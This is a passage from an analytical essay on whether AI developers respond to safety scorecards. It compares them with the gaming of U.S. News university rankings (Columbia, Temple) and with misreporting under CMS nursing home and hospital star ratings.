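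Meta is the best example of a developer that may have changed its practices because of a scorecard. The institute had advised it to do more risk assessment and publish the results, and by 2026 Meta had run more internal and outside tests and reported them in detail. But Meta had also reorganised its AI leadership and faced new legal duties, either of which could explain the change.

The institute has had less success with advice that requires bigger sacrifices from companies. In December 2025 it asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. Seven months later, reviewers still described both companies as hostile to regulation.

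Praise has not reliably kept good practices in place either. In July 2025 the institute commended Anthropic for running the only trials that used human participants to measure biological risk, and for not training its models on users' data. By December, Anthropic had completed a round of risk assessment without such a trial and had begun to train on users' conversations by default. It gave a plausible reason for the first change, saying that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

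Developers say little in public about their grades. Mistral complained to Axios about the Index's method but did not promise to change anything. It said open models that outsiders can examine are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe".

### Three explanations

*Grades may be too weak to matter.* When Anthropic explained how it had hoped its policy would make AI safer, it listed pressure on its own staff, imitation by rivals, agreement about risks and cooperation with governments, but not outside ratings. Yet this episode cannot show that companies would ignore a serious penalty, because the Index never imposed one. Anthropic could have predicted that it would stay first whatever it did about the pledge.

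*Developers may respond to grades only when doing so places little burden on them.* This explanation fits the survey answers, Anthropic's whistleblowing policy and much of the new information that companies gave Stanford's transparency index. It fits less well with the companies that went a year without taking easy steps that would have earned them points. It can explain the withdrawn pause pledges only if the burden includes future limits, because keeping a pledge in a document takes no effort today but restricts what the company can do later.

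*Competition may outweigh reputation.* The companies' own texts support this most directly. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their commitments depend on what rivals do. In 2026, both also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but neither offered to go first. Google DeepMind's chief executive said that year that he would support a pause only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

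Anthropic also accepted much more damage to its reputation than a letter grade could do. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. If the prospect of that reaction did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing the pledge, a lower grade in one domain would probably not have stopped it either.

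Competition best explains why companies withdrew their pause pledges, though the evidence comes largely from companies that would rather blame their rivals than admit they want fewer constraints. Williams and Freund accept that competitive pressure is real, but point out that a company that believes this should be campaigning harder for regulation that binds everyone. The disclosures are better explained by how easy they are to make. The two explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that any gaming of AI scorecards is more likely to involve extra documents and convenient answers than difficult changes in how a company works.

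A better test of the grades' influence may come soon, because in July 2026 the institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect that month without restoring the commitment, but the company had probably finished drafting it before the grades came out.

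## University rankings

Max Tegmark hoped that AI companies would treat the AI Safety Index as universities treat the U.S. News college rankings. He thought the companies might not enjoy their grades, but would feel driven to do better the next year if the grades were public and attracted attention. IEEE Spectrum reported his comments in *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, a December 2024 article quoted in a post on DeepLearning.AI's forum.

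Universities work hard to raise their U.S. News rank, much harder than AI developers seem to work to raise their safety grades. But some of that work has raised the numbers without improving education, and at least two universities submitted incorrect figures.

### Where the numbers come from

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American universities since the 1980s. In the 2022 edition of its national ranking, 20% of a university's score came from a survey in which college presidents, provosts and admissions deans rated other institutions. The other 80% came from figures that universities compiled about themselves, such as graduation rates, class sizes and spending per student. Universities must report some of these figures to the federal government. They publish others by choice, and they send some only to U.S. News. This breakdown comes from *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's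 U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022), a report by a Columbia University mathematician. Columbia fell sixteen places in the ranking later that year.

A weakness of reputation surveys is that past rankings can influence them. For its separate ranking of law schools, U.S. News surveys law professors, practising lawyers and judges. In Academe's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, the law professor Donna Young describes the brochures that law schools send these people every year. One used a past result to promote the school, boasting that an institute had "shot up six spots" in a U.S. News ranking.

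### What law schools did for their rank

The sociologists Wendy Nelson Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how law schools respond to the U.S. News rankings in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Law schools suited this research because U.S. News was the only ranker that mattered to them and it used the same measures for every school. Espeland and Sauder drew on interviews with more than 200 people, including applicants, students, deans, professors, employers, and admissions and careers staff.

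Reactivity here means that people change their behavior because someone is measuring it. This can happen through self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school drops a few places for no good reason, strong applicants may go elsewhere, and the school may then come to deserve its lower rank. It can also happen through commensuration, the sociologists' term for putting very different things on a single scale. Once every law school has a number, a tiny gap between two of them looks like a difference in quality.

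Espeland and Sauder found that schools improved some of their figures by changing who counted toward them. U.S. News used to leave part-time students out of its figures on admission test scores, so schools could move applicants with weaker scores into part-time programs. This raised a school's average score while still letting it teach these students and collect their fees. Schools also hired their own graduates for temporary jobs, which raised the share of graduates who were employed when the school compiled its figures.

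Schools also made changes that involved no trick, such as putting money and staff time into what U.S. News measured, and they had less reason to spend either on what it did not measure. According to Academe, the rankings left out teaching quality, the accessibility of teachers and tuition, which students had listed among the most important influences on their choice of school.

Individual employees felt the pressure too. One careers director told the researchers that her dean had just fired her, blaming her for a fall from 36th place to 38th. A drop of two places could easily be noise, and a careers director doesn't control most of what U.S. News measures.

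Interviews like these are good evidence that schools used these tactics and why, but weaker evidence of how common each tactic was or whether the tactics made graduates worse lawyers.

### Columbia's class sizes

Columbia rose from 18th place in 1988 to second in the 2022 ranking, further than any other leading university. To find out why, Thaddeus compared the figures Columbia had given U.S. News with information it had published elsewhere.

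Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest share among the top 100 universities. Most leading universities publish a standard form, the Common Data Set, which anyone can use to check such a figure. Columbia filled in the form but kept it private. Chicago and Rochester, which reported the next-highest shares, did not publish theirs either, although nobody has shown that their figures were wrong.

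But Columbia did list its courses online, with the number of students in each section, and the Internet Archive kept the lists after Columbia took them down. Thaddeus copied them into a spreadsheet and removed the kinds of classes that the rules exclude, such as laboratory sections. That left 3,798 classes at levels meant at least partly for undergraduates and 939 more advanced ones. The rules count only classes with at least one undergraduate, which the lists did not show, so Thaddeus calculated the share of small classes twice, once with all 939 advanced classes and once with none of them. This put the share between 62.7% and 66.9%. Even under the more favorable assumption, Columbia's figure was more than 15 points too high.

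He checked other figures in similar ways. The last column of the table gives the corrections in Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022).

| Measure | Weight in ranking | Columbia's figure in the 2022 ranking | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8%, for all class sizes | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
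| Classes with 50 or more | part of the same 8% | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% | not in the announcement |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most about 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | not in the announcement |

The 74.1% comes from Columbia's report to the federal government, which listed 1,662 part-time faculty outside the medical school. Columbia had told U.S. News that there were 173. Thaddeus could not find an explanation for the gap.

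Columbia at first defended its numbers. Officials said the 100% figure for faculty with top degrees had been rounded up, and the blog post *The 100 percent figure was rounded up* (2022) takes its title from that explanation. Thaddeus had already ruled this out by finding 69 faculty members without such a degree, too many for the share to round to 100% even if every professor in the medical and professional schools had one.

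In June 2022 Columbia said it would not submit data for the next ranking, and in September it admitted that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees. Its corrected share of small classes, 57%, was even lower than Thaddeus's estimate. This may be partly because the correction covers fall 2021, a later term than those behind the ranking, and Thaddeus had found that classes were growing. The corrected share was still well above the median for national universities, 47.9%. Columbia did not say that anyone had misreported the numbers on purpose.

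U.S. News placed Columbia 18th that September, down from second. Columbia had sent no data for the new edition, and the two measures it admitted misreporting together carried only 11% of the weight, so the fall is a poor measure of how much the false figures had raised its rank.

Students sued, arguing that the false data had enticed them to enrol and let Columbia overcharge them. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that the university agreed in 2025 to pay $9 million without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement that still needed a judge's approval. The settlement covered about 22,000 students. If all of them claimed a share, each would get about $273 after legal fees, according to a New York Times article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025).

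### Temple's online MBA

A jury found that the false reporting at Temple University in Philadelphia was deliberate. Moshe Porat, dean of Temple's Fox School of Business, watched the rankings closely and had formed a committee to study them. He stopped using the committee in about 2013, and one employee, Marjorie O'Neill, then prepared the answers to U.S. News with little supervision and reported directly to him.

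*United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (2023), an opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes the scheme that prosecutors proved at trial. By 2014, Porat, O'Neill and a professor named Isaac Gottlieb had worked out how U.S. News calculated its scores. They then reported that every student in the online MBA program had taken the GMAT, a business school admission test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Keep a lid on it,’ ousted Temple dean Moishe Porat said* (2021) reported from the trial that a colleague had put the true number at 42 of 255 students in a September 2017 email. The school later put it at 50.

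The law firm Jones Day investigated for Temple University, whose *Findings and Recommendations from Jones Day Investigation into Rankings Information* also describes smaller distortions. O'Neill, whom the document does not name, rounded some students' grade averages up to the next tenth, so that 3.22 became 3.30. The survey asked for the average debt of graduates with debt, but the school reported the average for all graduates, which was lower. The school also made classes look smaller by dividing the number of students by the number of instructors and "academic coaches". Jones Day could not establish whether the debt figure was deliberately false or a mistake, and it called the school's interpretation of the class-size item questionable.

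The online program rose from ninth place in 2014 to first in 2015 and stayed there for four years. Its enrollment grew from 133 to 336. The part-time MBA rose from 53rd to 7th with the help of other false figures, and its enrollment grew from 88 to 194. The government estimated that the extra students paid nearly $40 million in tuition. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, but former students testified that they had chosen Fox for its rank. Gottlieb had also told Porat in an email that ranking first could add 100 to 200 students a year.

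William Rieth, who worked in admissions, told O'Neill twice in 2017 that the GMAT figure was wrong. U.S. News had become suspicious a year earlier because Fox's website said that applicants could get the test waived. It emailed the school about this, and O'Neill replied without addressing the question. U.S. News still ranked the program first, without correcting the false figure.

The figure came to light in January 2018, when John Byrne, editor of the business school news site Poets&Quants, published an article asking how Temple had reached 100%. Poets&Quants' *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Former Temple Business Dean's Appeal* (2025) describes his part in the case. Fox administrators knew the number could not be right. Porat still held a champagne toast to the ranking that day, but under pressure from colleagues he agreed to tell U.S. News. Poets&Quants' *AG Looking Into Temple MBA Ranking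 Scandal* (2018) cites sources who credited a whistleblower with getting the school to confess. The confession probably required both Byrne's article and the insiders, since Rieth's warnings had achieved nothing until the number was in the news.

U.S. News removed the online program from its ranking and later placed it 41st. Enrollment dropped to 144 and then to 106, though news of the fraud may have deterred applicants as much as the lower rank did. A jury convicted Porat of fraud in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2023.

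Jones Day's *Rossier Rankings Report* (2022) found that the University of Southern California's education school left its less selective doctorate out of its admissions figures from at least 2013 to 2021. From 2018, the survey's instructions explicitly required schools to include that degree.

### The law schools' withdrawal and the turn to public data

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had always ranked first, announced that it would stop supplying data for the law school ranking. Harvard's law school joined it the same day, and dozens of others followed.

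One of Yale's complaints was about a rule that made gaming harder. U.S. News gave less credit for jobs that a law school paid for itself, which discouraged schools from hiring their own graduates to improve their employment figures. But the rule also applied to the public-interest law fellowships that Yale pays for, and its dean objected that the ranking treated graduates who held them almost as if they were unemployed.

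U.S. News responded in January 2023 that it would rank the schools with or without their cooperation, using data that their accreditor, the American Bar Association, requires them to publish. It also reduced the weight of the reputation surveys, gave more weight to employment and bar exam results, and gave full credit for long-term fellowships that schools fund.

Public data should make outright false reporting harder. Columbia and Temple sent U.S. News their class sizes and GMAT figures, respectively, in a form that outsiders could not check, and the false numbers lasted until someone found other evidence. When Columbia first published its Common Data Set, its reported share of small classes dropped from 82.5% to 57%. This is only one case, and Columbia was under intense scrutiny by then, but it suggests that people count more carefully when others can see how they counted.

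Other kinds of gaming can continue after the change, because universities still compile the public data. Columbia, for example, told the federal government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in a year, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for the same year list $1.2 billion of spending on patient care, which is missing from the government report, although the two totals agree to the dollar. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had reported much of the cost of treating patients as instruction. That was the most favorable category available, because U.S. News counted every dollar of instruction but only about a third of each research dollar at Columbia. Thaddeus accepts that the two accounts may follow different rules, and he does not call the government report false.

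The student-faculty ratio is also public, and Columbia has reported 6 to 1 every year since 2008. Thaddeus followed the official guidelines and calculated a higher ratio, between 8 to 1 and 11 to 1, apparently because Columbia left out graduate students who should count. All of the top ten universities appeared to do the same. Many less prestigious universities followed the guidelines, so their honest reporting made them look worse than their competitors.

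Accurate public figures can mislead as well. More than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates in fall 2020 were transfer students, whom U.S. News leaves out of its graduation rates. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 85% of transfer students graduated within six years, compared with 96% of other students. Including transfer students would have lowered Columbia's rate to 92% and its place on that measure from 6th to 26th. Columbia reported these figures correctly. Leaving transfer students out of the rate gives a university little reason to help them finish. Similarly, law schools could once admit weaker applicants part-time without lowering their averages.

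The new rules may again allow a law school with enough money to improve its employment figures by funding jobs for its own graduates, provided the jobs are long-term. Employment also now counts for more in the rankings. A year-long fellowship helps a graduate far more than a few weeks of temporary work, so even a school that funded one to raise its rank would be doing some good.

U.S. News also dropped class size and faculty degrees from its national university ranking in 2023. Universities can no longer raise their rank by misreporting class sizes, but the ranking also no longer rewards them for keeping classes small.

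Sauder had expected this kind of shift. U.S. News and the American Bar Association had already tightened their rules on employment, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. In an interview quoted in GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder described "a continual game" in which schools find a way around each improvement. Public data has probably reduced false reporting, and more of the gaming now probably involves choices about whom to count and how to label things. The second claim is based mostly on how the rules work and on what universities did before 2023.

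### What carries over to AI developers

AI scorecards also rely on self-reported data, the weakness that mattered most at Columbia and Temple. The Temple case suggests that asking questions is not enough, since U.S. News noticed a contradiction, asked about it, got an evasive answer and published the ranking anyway. The Future of Life Institute would face the same choice if a developer's survey answer conflicted with its system card.

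Ranks are as visible in AI as in education. Axios, for example, covered Meta's rise and xAI's fall in the July 2026 index. The gaps between developers with neighbouring ranks can also be tiny. A dean who fires someone over a difference of two places in a ranking is mistaking noise for information, and an AI executive could do the same.

Fox praised O'Neill in her performance reviews for improvements in its rank, which gave her a personal reason to produce good numbers. It is less clear whether AI developers have staff whose job is to manage their grades. Someone at each participating developer has to answer the raters' surveys, but there is no public evidence that any developer pays or promotes people according to its grade.

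Fox's team could also work out precisely which changes would raise a school's ranking, because U.S. News used a formula. A developer could do the same with SaferAI's checklist or Stanford's 100 indicators. The AI Safety Index is harder to game because it has no such formula.

The largest difference is that rankings affect a university's income. Thousands of applicants choose a university partly by its rank and then pay tuition, so Fox could estimate how much money a higher place was worth. AI developers have no equivalent group of customers. Businesses and job-seekers may look at safety grades, but nobody has shown that enough of them do to affect a developer's income. This probably explains much of why developers have ignored easy advice from the raters, and it also gives them less reason to cheat. Tegmark's hope depends on the grades coming to matter more, which would give developers more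 reason both to improve and to game the ratings.

Porat's conviction also depended on money. He argued on appeal that rankings are not property, and the court answered that the jury had convicted him of defrauding students of their tuition, not of their school's rank. To bring a similar case against a developer that gave a rater false answers, prosecutors would have to identify someone whose money the developer had meant to get through the grade.

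Outsiders would also find it harder to catch a developer gaming its rating. Thaddeus could check Columbia's figures without its cooperation because the university had put its course enrollments online. When a developer runs a safety test on an unreleased model, the only public record may be the developer's own account.

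## Star ratings of nursing homes and hospitals in the United States

American nursing homes report most of their own quality data, much as AI developers do, but hospital and payroll records cover some of the same facts. Researchers who compared these records with the homes' reports found that more than two in five serious falls were missing from the reports, and that average staffing figures fell by 12% when the government began taking them from payroll records.

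The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has given star ratings to nursing homes since 2008 and to hospitals since 2016. CMS runs Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for people over 65.

### How a nursing home gets its stars

Under CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, each nursing home has an overall rating of one to five stars and separate ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality measures.

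- *Health inspections.* Government inspectors visit about once a year without warning, and also when someone complains. CMS compares each home with others in its state, and Chief Healthcare Executive, a trade publication, notes that only the top 10% can get five stars.
- *Staffing.* CMS calculates hours of nursing per resident per day and adjusts them for how ill the residents are. Until 2018 the homes supplied these figures with little checking.
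- *Quality measures.* These include the share of residents who have a serious fall, develop pressure sores or take antipsychotic drugs. Most come from the Minimum Data Set, an assessment that the home's own staff complete for each resident. Others come from claims, the bills that hospitals and other providers send to Medicare.

CMS calculates a nursing home's overall rating by adjusting its inspection stars. Under the first version of the rules, set out in CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009), a home gained a star if it had four or five stars for staffing and fewer for inspections. It gained another if it had five stars for quality measures. It lost a star for a one-star rating on either part. A home with one star for inspections could gain only one star in total. Since July 2022, a home has needed five stars for staffing to gain a star from that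 part.

These examples show the effect:

| Inspections | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall, 2009 rules | Overall, since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Under the original rules, a nursing home that inspectors rated below average could receive four stars because of the figures it reported about itself, and so rank above a home that inspectors rated higher but that reported unremarkable figures.

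Nursing homes had a financial incentive to gain extra stars. Werner and others found that after CMS released the ratings, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6% (cited in Yaraghi et al., Brookings, 2016).

CMS has one general defense against rising scores. Every six months, it raises the thresholds for the quality-measure stars by half of the latest improvement, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit homes. If the average score goes up by ten points, the thresholds go up by five. This slows star inflation, but the thresholds rise whether the improvement is real or invented, so an honest home whose care stays the same can lose a star because its competitors have stopped recording residents' falls.

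### Suspicious stars in California

In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) tried to estimate how many nursing homes inflate their ratings. They studied 1,219 homes in California from 2009 to 2013 and matched their star ratings to financial reports and patient complaints, both of which state agencies collect.

A summary by NIHCM (2017), a health research foundation, describes the method. Han and his colleagues first compared complaints at homes with the same inspection result but different overall ratings, and then at homes with the same overall rating but different inspection results. If the stars from self-reported data reflect better care, a home that gained them should attract fewer complaints than a home with the same inspection result that did not. The researchers then used homes with no evidence of inflation to model the highest rating a home with given characteristics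 could be expected to reach, and labelled any home that exceeded its maximum a likely inflator.

University of Connecticut researchers estimated that between 6% and 8.5% of nursing homes were likely inflating their ratings. According to the university's own report, UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings*, the problem was worse among larger and for-profit homes.

This is indirect evidence. A home could beat the model's prediction because it has an exceptional head nurse, and the researchers did not check any home's records against what happened to its residents. The method also catches only homes whose overall rating looks too high, so it would miss a home that hides a few falls without gaining a star.

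### Falls that only the hospital recorded

Researchers can check nursing homes' reporting of falls more directly by comparing it with hospitals' bills to Medicare. If a resident falls and breaks a hip, the hospital's bill gives the diagnosis, and the nursing home should have recorded the fall in the resident's assessment.

Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry's *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls* (2020) identified 150,828 major injury falls among nursing home residents in hospital claims from 2011 to 2015. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them. They reported 62.9% of falls among long-stay residents but 47.2% among short-stay residents, and 59.0% among white residents but 46.4% among non-white residents. In comparisons between homes, one with many Black or Hispanic residents may appear safer than it is partly because its staff record fewer of their injuries.

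The US health department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, repeated this check with newer data. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers falls among Medicare-enrolled residents who went to hospital. According to LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), from an advocacy group for residents, homes left nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023 out of their assessments. For-profit homes, chains and large homes had the worst reporting records.

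The two studies used different methods, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, homes did not report about 42% of falls in the first study and 43% in the second, nearly a decade later. There is no sign that publishing the measure in that time made homes report more honestly.

The inspector general also found that the homes with the lowest fall rates on Medicare's comparison website were among the least likely to report falls, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing homes fail to report 43% of most serious falls*. This is partly because leaving out falls lowers the published rate. For families choosing a home, it means that lower rates are less trustworthy.

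Neither study shows that homes left the falls out to protect their stars. HHS OIG says only that providers may have a disincentive to report events that would lower their scores. Overworked staff may also forget to complete an assessment after a resident has left for hospital. Slides from a webinar on the report, published by LTCCC (2026), cite a 2023 investigation of home health agencies, which found that 55% of such falls were inaccurately reported. The problem therefore extends beyond nursing homes, but this doesn't show whether ratings are the motive, because Medicare publishes ratings of those agencies too.

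The California estimate of 6% to 8.5% and the inspector general's 43% are consistent because the first is a share of homes whose overall rating looks implausibly high, and the second is a share of falls. Many homes can omit falls while few gain an overall star by doing so, because falls are one measure among many and a home must earn five stars for the whole part of the rating that includes them to gain that star.

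### The 2021 investigation

*Maggots, Rape and Yet Five Stars* (Silver-Greenberg and Gebeloff, The New York Times, 2021) found that homes with five stars for quality measures were nearly as likely to fail an inspection as to do very well in it. The two parts of the rating cover somewhat different things, which could explain some of the mismatch. An inspector may, for example, cite a dirty kitchen that has no bearing on falls. But the reporters also found that the homes' data was often wrong, nearly always in the homes' favor, and that the government rarely audited it.

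The inspections also raised doubts. Some homes seemed to know when a surprise visit was coming, and inspectors who found abuse or neglect at five-star homes rarely judged it serious enough to lower the rating. Outside inspection is better evidence than self-reporting only if inspectors arrive unannounced and are willing to mark a home down.

A second Times investigation that year, *Phony Diagnoses Hide High Rates of Drugging at Nursing Homes*, showed how a home could lower its published rate of antipsychotic use by diagnosing residents with schizophrenia. Homes sometimes give antipsychotics to people with dementia to keep them quiet, which can be dangerous. The published rate left out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a proper treatment. The Times found that one in nine residents had this diagnosis, compared with about one in 150 people in the general population. At least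 21% of all residents were on antipsychotics, while the official rate was below 15%.

In January 2023 CMS announced audits of schizophrenia coding, and it now lowers the quality-measure stars of homes that fail them. In January 2026 it also changed its antipsychotic measure to use insurance claims as well as the homes' assessments, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*, from AHCA/NCAL, the main trade association for nursing homes. The measure can now count a drug that a home leaves out of its assessment if a pharmacy has billed for it.

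### Payroll records as a test of verification

Until 2018, a home's staffing stars depended on a form covering about two weeks, which it filled in at its yearly inspection. Since then CMS has used the Payroll-Based Journal, a system in which homes submit the hours each employee worked each day. The entries must match payroll records and invoices that CMS can audit. A home can still lie, but it would have to falsify records that also determine its employees' pay.

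The switch is a good natural experiment in verification because it completely replaced the source of the data while the homes, their residents and probably their true staffing changed little.

Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News compared the two sets of figures in a 2018 article for The New York Times. Of more than 14,000 homes, seven in ten had lower staffing under the payroll system, and average staffing was 12% lower. The daily figures also showed swings that a two-week total did not. An average home had nearly twice as many residents per worker on its worst-staffed days as on its best-staffed days.

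Not all of the 12% was false reporting. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) used payroll data to show that homes often bring in more staff when they expect inspectors. A form that covered only the weeks around an inspection could be accurate and still overstate staffing for the rest of the year. The two systems also had different rules about whose hours counted. The switch removed all these distortions at once, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

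Replacing the old form quickly affected star ratings. In July 2018, CMS gave one star for staffing to almost 1,400 homes, about one in eleven, because they had too many days without a registered nurse or could not document that they had one. The old form did not show on which days a home had no registered nurse.

Payroll records also let CMS measure weekend staffing and staff turnover, which depend on knowing who worked on which day. CMS added both measures to its website in January 2022 and to the star rating that July. With these measures in place, a home gains less by adding staff on weekdays or around an inspection and running short the rest of the time.

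Some room for manipulation remains. A home can list a nurse who spends most of the day on paperwork as a nurse who cares for residents, since payroll proves that the home paid someone but not what the person did. It can also influence the adjustment for illness. In simplified form, the adjusted figure is

adjusted hours = (reported hours / expected hours) × national average.

The expected hours depend on the home's own assessments of how ill its residents are. If a home reports 3.6 hours per resident and CMS expects 4.0, CMS credits it with 90% of the national average. If the home describes its residents as healthier, so that CMS expects only 3.6 hours, it reaches the average without hiring anyone. But Medicare pays more for sicker residents, so a home that did this would lose income. The two incentives to misreport partly cancel out, which is an apparently unplanned safeguard that costs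 less than an audit.

The switch to verified staffing figures did not make homes more careful with the rest of the data they reported themselves. The inspector general's count of unreported falls comes from 2022 and 2023, when CMS had already been verifying staffing for four years.

### The hospital rating and its early method

Hospitals have less control over their overall rating than nursing homes do, because much of it comes from insurance claims and patient surveys. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a presentation for hospitals, describes how CMS combines 52 measures in five groups. Mortality, safety of care, readmissions and patient experience each count for 22% of a hospital's summary score, and timely and effective care counts for 12%. Within each group, CMS puts the measures on a common scale and takes a simple average. An algorithm then sorts hospitals with similar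 summary scores into five clusters, one for each star rating. CMS does this separately for hospitals with enough measures in three, four or five groups, so that small hospitals are compared mostly with one another.

The simple average dates from 2021. Before that, CMS used a latent variable model, which assumes that a group of measures reflects one hidden quality. For each measure, the model had roughly this form:

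hospital's result = average result + loading × hidden quality + error.

The model estimated the loadings from the data and gave high loadings to measures that correlated with others in their group. A measure's influence therefore depended on these correlations rather than on how much it mattered to patients. Safety measures are only weakly correlated, since a hospital that prevents one kind of infection may still have trouble with hip operations. In such a group, one measure could determine almost the whole score, and a different one could do so when the data changed.

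In 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would fall from five stars to three, and its analysts traced most of the drop to a change in how safety measures were weighted. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) postponed the release of the ratings. The weighting method also weakened the incentive to improve safety, because a hospital had little to gain from improving a measure with almost no weight and could not know in advance which measures those would be.

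The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main lobby group, told CMS in 2019 that most of its proposed fixes were inadequate or too vague. AHA (2019) supported three, including comparison among similar hospitals and "explicit" scoring, in which people choose and publish the weights. CMS later adopted both. Hospitals now know how much each measure counts, so they can target the score more easily, but they also have a reason to improve all eight safety measures instead of guessing which one to focus on.

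### The limit on hospitals with poor safety scores

Simple averaging still allowed a hospital to get five stars despite having some of the worst safety results in the country. Under the current weights, a one-point drop in a hospital's safety score lowers its summary score by 0.22 points. The hospital can make up the loss by gaining about 0.28 points in each of the other four groups, so friendlier staff and fewer readmissions can offset a high infection rate.

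In November 2025, CMS finalized a two-stage change. Its *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025) gives the terms, and Mondaq, a legal news site, reports the agency's estimates from 2024 data.

| | 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is subject to it | lowest quarter on safety, with at least three safety measures | the same |
| Effect | no more than four stars | one star fewer, but never below one |
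| Estimated number affected | 14 of 2,847 hospitals | 459 of 2,847 hospitals |

The second stage replaces the first, so a five-star hospital with poor safety will fall to four stars and not to three.

The 2026 cap works because a hospital in the lowest quarter on safety cannot earn a fifth star through its results in other groups and has to move up on safety instead. The cap has no effect below five stars, so a three-star hospital with poor safety can still reach four by improving in other groups. The 2027 deduction affects many more hospitals but is a weaker barrier for most of them, because a hospital can earn back the lost star in other groups unless that star is the fifth.

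The cap lowered the ratings of only 15 hospitals, or 0.5% of the 3,203 with stars, according to the slides from CMS's January presentation, *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026). Those 15 would otherwise have received five stars, as 385 other hospitals still did. CMS was due to publish the ratings on 13 May, and TechTarget reported that month that the published ratings reflected the cap.

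According to figures on the slides, 844 rated hospitals, about a quarter of the total, are exempt because they have fewer than three safety measures. CMS says hospitals generally cannot choose which data it collects from them, and a missing measure usually means too few cases for a reliable result. The exemption therefore probably offers little opportunity for gaming, but it means a small hospital can have five stars with little evidence about its safety.

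CMS planned no mark on its website for hospitals affected by the cap, so they look like any other four-star hospital. A patient willing to accept an average hospital with good safety has to open the detailed results to find out which average hospitals to avoid.

### What the hospitals object to

America's Essential Hospitals (2025), which represents hospitals that treat many poor patients, agreed that safety should be central and that the old method could give high ratings to hospitals with low safety scores. However, it opposed the remedy.

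The association's first objection is that people with chronic illness, malnutrition or no stable home may get more infections even when staff follow every protocol. Without better adjustment for this, it argues, the rule will penalize hospitals for the patients they treat. The objection is reasonable. A hospital worried about losing its star might also become less willing to take such patients, a risk that report cards on surgeons also create. But if CMS adjusts by expecting more infections among poor patients, a hospital that gives them worse care will find it easier to look acceptable.

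The association also objects to singling out the lowest quarter of hospitals. A hospital's place depends on its competitors, so it could lose a star while its own safety stayed the same, and some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, however safe they all become. The association would prefer a fixed benchmark, so that hospitals would know what they must achieve and could all succeed. The benchmark would need regular revision, though, or it would become as easy to pass as the nursing homes' old thresholds.

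Many hospitals' ratings already change from year to year. Of the 2,853 hospitals that CMS rated in both 2025 and 2026, 53% kept the same number of stars, 29% gained at least one and 18% lost at least one. New measures caused some of these changes. A rule that takes a whole star from hospitals just below a cutoff will probably cause more.

Hospitals might also underreport infections, a risk the association does not mention. Six of the eight safety measures are infection rates, which start from the hospitals' own reports. CMS checks the records of a sample of hospitals each year. Once a single group of measures can lower a hospital's rating by a star, hospitals have more reason to underreport, and the checks matter more.

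### What AI raters have in place of inspectors and payrolls

The three parts of the nursing home rating correspond poorly to the information AI raters have. Nothing in the scorecards resembles a health inspection, in which an official with legal powers arrives unannounced and records what they find. Outside testers usually examine an AI model at its developer's invitation.

Scorecards of AI developers also rarely use evidence comparable to payroll records. Those records improved the nursing home staffing data because homes already kept them for another purpose and would find them awkward to falsify. AI developers must have similar records, such as what they pay safety staff and how much computing power they give them, but the raters do not see them. The closest equivalent to hospital claims data is the small part of the AI Safety Index based on benchmark results, court rulings and press reports.

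Most of the rest resembles the Minimum Data Set. The falls missing from that data set were discovered only because a hospital had sent a bill. An alarming test result left out of a system card would usually leave no such record, so the lack of proven cases is weak evidence that AI developers report everything. They may well be more honest than nursing homes, though, since they have less to gain from a good grade.

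## Surgeons' report cards and England's hospital star ratings

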